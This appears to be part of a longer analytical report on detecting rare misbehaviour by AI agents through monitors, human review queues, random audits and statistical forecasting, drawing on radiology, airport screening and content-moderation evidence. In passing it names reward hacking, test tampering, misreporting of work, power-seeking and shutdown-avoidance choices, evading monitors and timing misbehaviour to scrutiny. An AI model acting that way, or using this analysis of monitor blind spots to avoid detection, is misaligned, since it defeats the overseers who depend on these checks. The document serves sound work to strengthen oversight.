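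total recall = share monitored × share of monitored attacks that reach a person × share that the person escalates.

As a rough illustration, if the share monitored is half (the August figure for agent software) and the share that reaches a person is 80% (the figure from the planted transcripts), total recall would be at most 40%, even if the reviewers never made a mistake. The first figure is a share of text and the second comes from only five transcripts, so the real number could be very different. Planting more transcripts would be an easy way to improve the estimate. If 80 out of 100 reached a person, the confidence interval would narrow to 71–87%. Anthropic could repeat the test whenever it changed its filters.

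Outsiders have so far had little evidence beyond the company's own account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August findings for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the company's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. METR's separate investigation of the cybersecurity incidents should be more informative, because the agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff.

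Some incidents took months to detect. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar says that the earliest incident known at the time happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the letter expresses doubt that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident went undetected even longer, until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

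In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal serious misalignment. Anthropic had failed to notice about 141,000 test runs with unintended internet access until it went back to look. The objection is fair to raise against the monitoring regime as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the monitors themselves, because the incidents happened in tests that an outside partner built, and before the summer Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

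GovAI's request for escalation rates matters because reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed flags on training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for too long.

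## How human reviewers perform when real cases are rare

The calculations so far assume that the person at the end of a cascade judges every session correctly. Real reviewers make mistakes, and they miss a larger share of bad cases when bad cases are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The effect depends on the share of bad sessions among those the reviewer reads, which can be far higher than the share in the company's traffic.

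### Luggage and mammograms

In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers could look at each image for as long as they liked. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

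Experts also miss more cases in real work when those cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work. They spread these over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them each read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a session of about three hours, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary screening, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

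The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, a false alarm had no consequences for a patient, which may have made the radiologists more willing to report cancer. The clinic's miss rate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 45%, because it is based on only 50 cancers. But an experiment that varied only prevalence would be almost impossible to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

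A Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), found a similar effect. Radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without being told the proportion. The original screening had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women for further tests. The new readers recalled 81% and 33%. The likelihood ratio of a recall was therefore about 39 in ordinary screening and 2.5 in the study. The new readers didn't have the patients' earlier images or histories, which may explain some of their false alarms but not why they found more cancers.

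*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports similar effects among specialists who read cervical cancer tests and newly trained airport screeners. The screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rayed bags, and only the fourth set contained many. They detected a larger share of the threats in that set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement lasted into the fifth set, where threats were rare again.

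In a 2003 laboratory study of radiologists, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence made no difference to the area under the ROC curve. This seemed to contradict the findings above, but that area measures how well readers rank cases, whatever threshold they use for saying yes. The same group reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, which Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a change of threshold.

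### Why people miss rare cases

The main explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they say yes. Bayes' rule recommends exactly this to a reader who just wants to be right as often as possible. If a share *p* of cases is bad, that reader should call a case bad only when

likelihood ratio of the evidence > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

Reviewers tend to demand stronger evidence when real cases are rare. To judge that a case is probably real, they need evidence that is more likely to appear in a real case than in a harmless one if prevalence is 50%, and more than 99 times as likely if prevalence is 1%. Evans and colleagues think this habit is usually sensible, since most things that look like flying saucers are something else. It works badly in screening, where missing a real case is usually much worse than a false alarm.

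People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. They answer "no" faster, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which they looked at fewer objects before answering. But haste alone doesn't explain the effect. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the abstract of an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98% of the bags contained a target. The volunteers raised more false alarms than usual, but they didn't answer "yes" faster, which they would have done if people simply rushed the more common answer.

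Researchers still disagree about what else causes people to miss rare cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses may come from a habit of pressing the "no" button. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes the explanation that people stop searching too early, at least for moving displays. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. The right remedy depends on the cause. A rest might restore someone's attention, but it wouldn't necessarily change how much evidence they need before they report a case.

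### What this does to a review queue

The low-prevalence effect gives companies another reason to filter flags before people read them. In the three-stage example that started from one bad session in a million, the first two monitors left 81 bad sessions among about 10,000, or 0.8%, close to the share of cancers in the clinic that Evans and colleagues studied. The third monitor left 73 among 173, or 42%, close to the share in their laboratory session. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of the bad sessions left after two monitors and 12% of those left after three. They would find 57 bad sessions with two monitors and 64 with three.

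So the third monitor loses eight bad sessions, but the reviewers still find seven more than they would without it, and they do less than 2% of the reading. In general, if reviewers catch a share *h*₁ of the bad sessions in the sparse queue and *h*₂ in the richer one, an extra stage increases the number they find whenever

recall of the extra stage > *h*₁ ÷ *h*₂.

With these numbers, the extra stage needs a recall of at least 80%. The miss rates come from mammography, so the exact figure is unreliable for transcripts. When real cases make up more of the queue, reviewers would probably also escalate a larger share of the harmless sessions, as the Swedish radiologists did with healthy women. That seems acceptable, because someone will look again at an escalated session but probably not at one that a reviewer has dismissed.

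A review queue can contain many cases of one kind of misbehaviour and almost none of another. In the game Airport Scanner, players look for 78 kinds of forbidden item, 30 of which appear less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The very rare items may also have been harder to recognise. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory studies in which people's performance on each target likewise depended on how often that target appeared, not on how often targets appeared overall. A reviewer who sees overselling every day may therefore be no better prepared to spot covert sabotage.

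### Planting known cases

Most attempts to eliminate the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before they answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at yet. The effect did disappear when Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. But this method produces a false alarm on every image without a target, and the effect came back when other researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the chosen item was really a target. A review team with a fixed budget might still be able to use the first step, for example by asking a reviewer to choose the most suspicious of ten sessions for a full investigation.

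The most promising remedy is to give people more targets to find. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven interventions in 2007, and the only one that helped was showing people bursts of cases that had many targets and came with immediate feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that the bursts also led to more false alarms.

Airports already do something similar, called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and tells the screener it was a test once they spot it. Many countries require the system, mainly for training and for checking individual screeners. Airports that adopted it detected more threats than airports that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. The performance data are classified, so it's hard to say how much the system helps. In the United States,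 the government's audit office recommended that the airport security agency collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators (GAO, 2016).

Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students who searched for a T among Ls. Each student did 250 ordinary trials, a tenth of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T and were followed by feedback, which raised the share of trials with a T from 10% to 25%. In this version, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with hardly any false alarms.

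However, when students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting Ts helped them find Ts but did little to help them find Os. Eye tracking showed that this was because their eyes went to shapes that resembled the planted letter. In the last experiment, planted targets helped even without feedback, but only for the letter that the researchers planted often. With feedback, detection of the other letter also improved slightly.

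For AI monitoring, this suggests planting many kinds of misbehaviour and telling reviewers promptly when they miss one. If reviewers read 50 real transcripts a week and almost none are bad, adding about 17 planted ones would raise the share of bad transcripts to 25% and give reviewers a third more to read. The planted transcripts would also have to look like real misbehaviour. Otherwise, reviewers could get very good at spotting staged transcripts without getting any better at finding real misbehaviour.

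Planting cases also makes it possible to measure how many real cases reviewers miss, and this second benefit may be more valuable than the first. Evans and colleagues suggest routinely planting cases to check how many cancers a clinic misses. Anthropic has used planted transcripts to test a filter in its pipeline, and a company could test its reviewers the same way.

### Second readers and shorter shifts

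If two reviewers each miss 30% of bad cases, and their misses are independent, only 9% of bad cases get past both. But reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases, and two reviewers who both see few real cases will both demand strong evidence. Becker and colleagues report that experiments on whether a second reviewer reduces the low-prevalence effect have given conflicting results. Even if the effect remains, a second reviewer can still catch some of what the first one misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen, which supports using a second reviewer.

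The evidence for shorter shifts is more indirect. If Dewis and colleagues are right about wandering attention, frequent breaks should help. But the radiologists did better in a laboratory session of about three hours than the clinic had in its normal work, so tiredness within a session is probably not the main problem.

### Sorting cases with AI

The strongest evidence for any remedy comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it.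 The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Radiologists in the trial's AI group found more cancers with less reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that earlier results had shown a 44% cut in their reading workload. Standard screening takes two readings per mammogram, so this cut implies that roughly 88% of the AI group's mammograms had only one reader.

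The trial doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. The risk scores may have made radiologists more alert when reading high-risk cases, or the marks may have shown them where to look. The trial also differs from AI monitoring in that at least one radiologist read every mammogram, whereas usually nobody reads a session that a monitor gives a low score.

AI advice can also make people worse at finding rare cases. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had their radiologists read the same cancer-rich set again six weeks later, this time with an AI system tuned for ordinary screening. The share of cancers they recalled fell from 81% to 75%, and the share of healthy women they recalled fell from 33% to 14%. After seeing the AI's assessment, the two readers of each mammogram changed a "yes" to a "no" 168 times in all, and in 57 of those cases the woman had cancer. They changed a "no" to a "yes"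 six times. The session with AI always came second, so some of the difference may have other causes, but the readers clearly moved towards the AI's settings.

Seeing a monitor's low score could lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct suspicion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. It may therefore be better to use the score to decide which sessions reviewers read first, and to show it only after they reach a verdict.

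### From images to transcripts

Reading a transcript is different from reading a mammogram. The Swedish radiologists took an average of 21 seconds to double-read an examination without AI, while a full-time reviewer with 50 transcripts a week could spend about 48 minutes on each. The evidence in a transcript may be spread over hundreds of actions, or may be something the agent failed to mention. Transcript reviewers usually know that a monitor found the session suspicious, and may have a summary of its reasons.

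The change in threshold seems likely to carry over to transcript review, because it applies to any judgement under uncertainty. A reviewer who has seen 200 innocent explanations in a row will probably expect another. Early quitting may take a different form, such as skimming the later part of a transcript once the first part looks normal. The low prevalence effect is at least not limited to still images. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* describes earlier studies in which drivers were more likely to miss rare hazards than common ones.

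Reviewers might instead flag too much when a category is vague. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts missing rare targets with widening a category as clear examples of it become scarce. "Concerning behaviour" is a much vaguer category than "gun", so reviewers might start to escalate trivial cases as serious misbehaviour gets rarer. A company that counted escalations would then underestimate the improvement.

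Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence that people supervising agents stop paying close attention when they have to approve one action after another, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". They also describe shortcuts that experienced developers take, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts would fail in the very cases reviewers are looking for, where the agent has misdescribed its work or tampered with the tests. The paper recommends rotating people through the job and training them to recognise fatigue, but it is a position paper and doesn't test either measure.

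Approval fatigue resembles alert fatigue, in which people stop taking alarms seriously after too many false ones. Axelsson feared this would happen to security officers. Alert fatigue differs from the low-prevalence effect, which appears in laboratories where no machine raises alarms. A review team could easily suffer from both.

Neither is an obvious explanation for the clearest published case of reviewer error in AI, in which reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct flags on training environments, the sets of tasks on which the company trains its models. Problems in these environments were not rare. During a freeze of about a month that began in April 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. If a tenth of environments are flawed,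 about 91% of the example monitor's flags would be correct, even with its 1% false positive rate.

Workload is a more likely cause. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each flag. The criteria for dismissing a flag may also have been too loose, since the company is now tightening them. Planting more bad cases would probably do little to help reviewers who already see plenty. Having a second person recheck some of the dismissed flags might help more.

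## Using random audits to estimate an unknown rate

A company has to choose its monitors and thresholds before it knows how often its agents misbehave. It can estimate that rate by having reviewers audit a random sample of all the traffic. Counting the monitors' flags isn't enough, because the count leaves out whatever the monitors miss. But if misbehaviour is rare, reviewers have to read an enormous number of sessions to get a useful estimate.

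### How many sessions to read

If a share *p* of sessions is bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen sessions are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad session, this has to be no more than 5%, so

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

| Bad sessions | Sessions for a 95% chance of at least one bad one | Time at 50 a week | Sessions to estimate the rate to within 50% |
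|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | Under a week | 62 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 weeks | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 11.5 years | 154,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 1,150 years | 15 million |

The third column is based on the 50 transcripts that people at Anthropic review each week. The figures in the last column are larger because finding a single bad session gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If reviewers find exactly one bad session in 30,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 1.2 million to one in 5,400. They need to find about 15 bad sessions to estimate the rate to within 50% in either direction.

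These numbers assume that reviewers recognise every bad session they read. If they recognise only a share *r*, the first formula becomes 3 ÷ (*rp*). For a rate of one in 10,000, reviewers who recognise 70% of bad sessions, the share of cases that radiologists caught in ordinary screening, would need to read about 43,000 sessions instead of 30,000.

### What a clean audit shows

Reversing the same calculation gives the rule of three, which also gave the limits on false positive rates. If reviewers read *N* random sessions and find no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ *N*. If they catch only a share *r* of bad sessions, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (*rN*).

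Even a small audit can help a company choose a regime. Suppose reviewers read 50 random sessions a week for a year, or 2,600 sessions, and find nothing wrong. If they catch every bad session they read, the rate is below about one in 870. At most 9% of flags are then correct for the example monitor, which flags 90% of bad sessions and 1% of harmless ones. The company knows it needs a second stage of review, although it can't tell whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in a million. Confirmed flags provide a lower limit. If reviewers have confirmed 10 bad sessions among a million, the rate in that traffic is at least one in 100,000.

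When a monitor finds no cases in a very large number of sessions, the upper limit this puts on the rate depends on the monitor's recall, the share of cases it catches. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of sessions and that no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. If the number of sessions was 20 million, the upper limit on the rate is one in 6.7 million if the monitor catches every such case. The limit is one in 3.3 million at a recall of 50%, one in 330,000 at 5%, and one in 67,000 at 1%, and there is no limit at zero recall.

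Nobody knows the monitor's recall for behaviour this serious, but a small audit would give a tighter limit on the rate only if that recall were extremely low. A year of human review at 70% recall gives an upper limit of about one in 600. Monitoring 20 million sessions gives a tighter limit unless the monitor catches fewer than about one case in 11,000, which could happen if a model knew how to avoid it. Both limits assume that sessions are independent, so they are weaker if copies of a model misbehave together.

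### Correcting for an imperfect monitor

It's tempting to skip the audit and work out the rate from the share of sessions that the monitor flags. If that share is *m*, then

*m* = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*),

and solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on screening tests:

*p* = (*m* − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

This works well for common behaviour. If a monitor flags 30% of sessions and has a TPR of 90%, the corrected rate is 32.6% with an FPR of 1% and 31.8% with an FPR of 2%. But one of Anthropic's monitors flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read in April. Suppose its TPR is 90%:

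| False positive rate | Implied rate of bad sessions |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 in 128 |
| 1.0% | 1 in 445 |
| 1.1% | 1 in 889 |
| 1.2% | Zero |
| 1.3% | Negative, which is impossible |

A difference of 0.2 percentage points in the FPR is enough to change the estimate from a serious problem to no problem, and few tests of monitors could detect a difference that small. An error in the TPR matters much less. At an FPR of 1.0%, lowering the TPR from 90% to 70% changes the estimated rate of misbehaviour only from one in 445 to one in 345.

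Measuring a monitor's false positive rate accurately enough to estimate how often an AI misbehaves can take more work than the random audit the monitor was supposed to replace. To estimate a misbehaviour rate of one in 10,000 to within half its value with a monitor whose false positive rate is 1%, a developer would have to test the monitor on about 19 million sessions known to be harmless. A random audit would require about 154,000 sessions for the same precision.

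Pinterest faces the same problem when it uses AI models to label samples of content and estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). If 0.1% of views are of violating content and the labeller has an FPR of 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports are false. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally. It applies the correction when the FPR reaches roughly a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between AI and human labels gets close to the smallest change it wants to detect. It estimates both error rates from a random part of the same sample, because a separate test set might well contain easier or harder cases. Because false positives push a low rate upwards, its staff don't trust a sudden rise until they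 have relabelled the same items.

### Reading more of the high scores

A monitor can also help by letting reviewers sample flagged sessions at a higher rate. In a million sessions of which 100 are bad, the example monitor flags 10,089, including 90 bad ones, and leaves 989,911 unflagged, including 10 bad ones. If reviewers read 2,600 sessions chosen at random from the whole million, they have a 77% chance of finding no bad sessions. If they instead read 1,300 random flagged sessions and 1,300 random unflagged ones, they can expect to find about 12 bad sessions.

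Those 12 make up 0.46% of the sample, 46 times the true rate, so the reviewers have to reweight them. Each session counts as 1 ÷ (its chance of selection) sessions:

estimated number of bad sessions = sum of 1 ÷ π over the bad sessions found,

where π is the chance of selecting that session. A flagged session counts as about 7.8 sessions, and an unflagged one as about 761. Twelve bad flagged sessions therefore give an estimate of about 93 in the million, close to the true 100. The monitor's error rates don't appear anywhere in the formula, so nobody has to know them.

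Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged sessions. By the rule of three, even if reviewers find nothing in 1,300 of them, the monitor could have missed almost 2,300 bad sessions. In about 1.3% of such audits, reviewers would find one of the 10 bad sessions the monitor actually missed, and the estimate would jump from 93 to about 850. The estimate is right on average, but a single audit will usually give a slightly low figure and occasionally one that is far too high. If the monitor missed most of the misbehaviour, the usual figure would be much too low.

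Reviewers therefore shouldn't concentrate too heavily on flagged sessions. The standard rule gives each group a share of the sample in proportion to

share of all sessions × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the rate of bad sessions in that group. In the example, this puts 77% of the reading into unflagged sessions, even though the monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour. To use the rule, the company has to guess the rate among unflagged sessions, which is the thing it knows least about.

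YouTube handles this by updating its guesses every day from the previous 90 days of results. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that YouTube's owner, Google, commissioned, describes the method. YouTube divides views into four groups by risk score, with a fifth for videos that have no score, and people judge a random sample from each. In Barnett's hypothetical example, YouTube samples 4,000 views a day and 0.2% of all views violate the rules. The lowest-risk group contains 80% of views but gets 52% of the sample, while the highest-risk group contains 1% of views and gets 6%. The standard deviation of the daily estimate is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. The gain is modest because a fifth of the violations are in the lowest-risk group. Splitting the scored views into eight groups would reduce the standard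 deviation only to 0.052.

Pinterest doesn't use groups. It makes each item's chance of selection proportional to

views × (risk score^γ + ε).

The small constant ε gives even an item with a very low score a chance of being chosen, and the exponent γ controls how strongly the score affects that chance. At γ = 1, the share of violations in Pinterest's real samples was 6 to 11 times as high as when it sampled by views alone.

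In Dobi and colleagues' simulations with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. But at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few items with low scores had very large weights. Making the risk score much less accurate widened the interval by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate on average. So a poor monitor makes this kind of estimate noisier without biasing it, whereas a wrong error rate in the Rogan–Gladen correction biases the estimate however large the sample is.

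### The precedent in content moderation

Social media companies have published this kind of estimate for years. Facebook (2019) describes labelling a sample of the content that people see to estimate how much of it breaks its rules. It counts views rather than posts, since a violating post that nobody sees does little harm. An AI company might similarly give more weight to sessions in which an agent has access to sensitive systems.

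Facebook also tracks its proactive rate, the share of removed content that its own systems found before users reported it. For hate speech, the rate had risen to over 97% by 2021. But Facebook (2021) calls prevalence its most important metric, because the proactive rate doesn't show what the company misses.

Meta's latest figures, in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), are for the second quarter of 2026. Violent and graphic content made up 0.14–0.15% of views on Instagram and 0.20–0.21% on Facebook, where it was up from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events. Adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta also reports the precision of its enforcement, which is about 91% on Facebook. If an AI company published prevalence and precision for its agents, outsiders could judge how much misbehaviour there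 is and how often the company flags harmless sessions.

Barnett gives YouTube's measure, the Violative View Rate, as 0.18% for the first quarter of 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. (The review's conclusion puts the rate at about 0.01%, apparently by mistaking the margin of error for the rate.) The NZ Herald reports that the rate was 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017, and that YouTube would not disclose the total number of views of violating videos. A percentage is the right figure for choosing a monitor, but on a platform as large as YouTube, a low percentage can still mean a huge number of views.

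Outsiders can't easily check these estimates. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found that only Facebook, YouTube and Snap published prevalence, and that Facebook's exact method was unclear. Facebook had given more detail to an outside advisory group in confidence, according to *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Facebook, 2019). Barnett did not have access to YouTube's data and did not assess its classifier or the quality of its human reviewers. At these sample sizes, reviewers' mistakes are a bigger concern than sampling error. If reviewers wrongly called just 0.05% of harmless views violating, those mistakes would account for more than a quarter of a measured rate of 0.18%.

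Changes in labelling have already affected published figures. Nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. Better training had also raised the measured rate of violent content on Facebook, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). In March 2026, Meta said its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. The later fall in nudity on Facebook may partly reflect this new method, although Meta credits better enforcement.

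Changes in the rules can also change the measured rate. YouTube's rate rose slightly after it tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, as Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes. An AI company that expanded its definition of misalignment would see a similar rise. It could avoid confusion by having reviewers label one sample under both the old and new definitions.

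Some categories may be too vague to measure this way. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it cannot give prevalence figures for misinformation, though it does for bullying and harassment. Reviewers could probably apply a category like "deleted files without permission" consistently. "Scheming" may be closer to misinformation, because reviewers have to judge the model's beliefs and goals.

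Serious misbehaviour by agents seems to be much rarer than 0.2%, which is the biggest difference from content moderation. An AI company that read 4,000 random sessions a day would read 364,000 a quarter. If one in 10,000 were bad, it would find about 36, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. If one in a million were bad, it would have a 70% chance of finding none. At 48 minutes per session, the company would need 400 people reading for eight hours every day.

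AI labelling makes that more affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that it costs Pinterest less than a tenth as much as human review. If the example monitor labelled the 364,000 sessions and people checked only those it flagged, they would have about 3,700 to read each quarter, or 280 a week. Their checks would remove the false positives, but they would also have to read some of the unflagged sessions to look for misses.

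### Forecasting rare behaviour from tests

Developers can also try to predict rare misbehaviour before release. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one if it is repeated 10,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. Even if every answer in a test is harmless, some prompts will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the pattern among the highest can suggest what would happen with a larger number of prompts.

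Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. The researchers assume that for large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* are constants. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect this pattern in many cases. The researchers estimate the constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and use them to extrapolate.

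For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. One prompt in 10,000 should then exceed about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. However, small measurement errors grow quickly in the forecast. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would be 0.3%.

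Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts rather than just the most dangerous ones.

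The researchers also tested their forecasting method on misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, such as instructions to be a medical or sales assistant, and had it answer multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They forecast how often a system prompt would make the misaligned option the more likely choice, using test sets in which none did. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. Forecasts with an error that large would still distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in a million, which is often enough to choose between monitoring regimes. The larger problem is that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does as an agent.

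The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as real use. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, but users may find new uses for a model, and attackers will adapt to it. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would span six. They expect the pattern to continue, but they haven't tested it over that range.

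Measuring the elicitation probabilities is expensive too, since a probability of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of answers to a single prompt. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one specific harmful answer, which leaves out every other way of phrasing it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a better solution, known as importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by

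probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version.

This is the same reweighting used in an audit that samples more of the high-scoring sessions. It produced estimates of probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, and overall it required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

Their results also show that relying on a single answer per prompt can be misleading. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its single most likely answer, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, while an innocently reworded version had a 19% chance. A developer who tests only one wording could therefore misjudge the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

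Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and did so quite accurately. But they extrapolated to only about twice as many prompts, so their result supports long-range forecasts much less strongly than the tests by Jones and colleagues do.

There is even less evidence on misalignment. Angell and colleagues used two small models to estimate rates of flattery and made-up facts, with 20 leading questions for each behaviour. An AI judge decided which answers were bad, so its errors carry over into the estimates. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which only the developer has for most of the strongest models. If the unsafe version rarely misbehaves in the way the original does, a small sample will usually miss that behaviour and the estimate will be too low.

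The method would be harder to use on long agent sessions. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend it to several turns by multiplying the weights from each turn, but they tested it only on single answers. If each weight is typically 10% too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 2.6 after 100 turns and 20 after 1,000.

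## When copies of one model misbehave together or choose their moments

The formulas for random audits assume that sessions are independent. But all copies of a model share the same weights, so if one copy is disposed to misbehave, the others may be too. A capable model might also misbehave more or less often depending on how closely people are checking. In both cases, a company needs to know more than the average rate of misbehaviour to choose how to monitor.

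### Two deployments with the same average

In deployment A, there is a 1% chance that the whole model is misaligned. It misbehaves only if it is misaligned, and then in 20% of sessions. In deployment B, every session has a 0.2% chance of misbehaviour, independently of the others. The average rate is 0.2% in both.

Suppose reviewers read 50 random sessions. If the model in A is misaligned, they have about a one in 70,000 chance of finding no bad sessions (0.8^50). In B, they find at least one bad session only 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.998^50). The table shows what they could expect in 100,000 sessions with the example monitor (90% recall, 1% false positive rate).

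| | A, model aligned (99% likely) | A, model misaligned (1% likely) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 0 | 20,000 | 200 |
| Flags | 1,000 | 18,800 | 1,180 |
| Precision | 0% | 96% | 15% |
| Chance that 50 random sessions include a bad one | 0% | Almost 100% | 9.5% |

At the average rate of 0.2%, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 15%, but nobody monitoring A would see that figure. Either every flag would be false, or there would be about 19 times as many flags and nearly all of them would be right.

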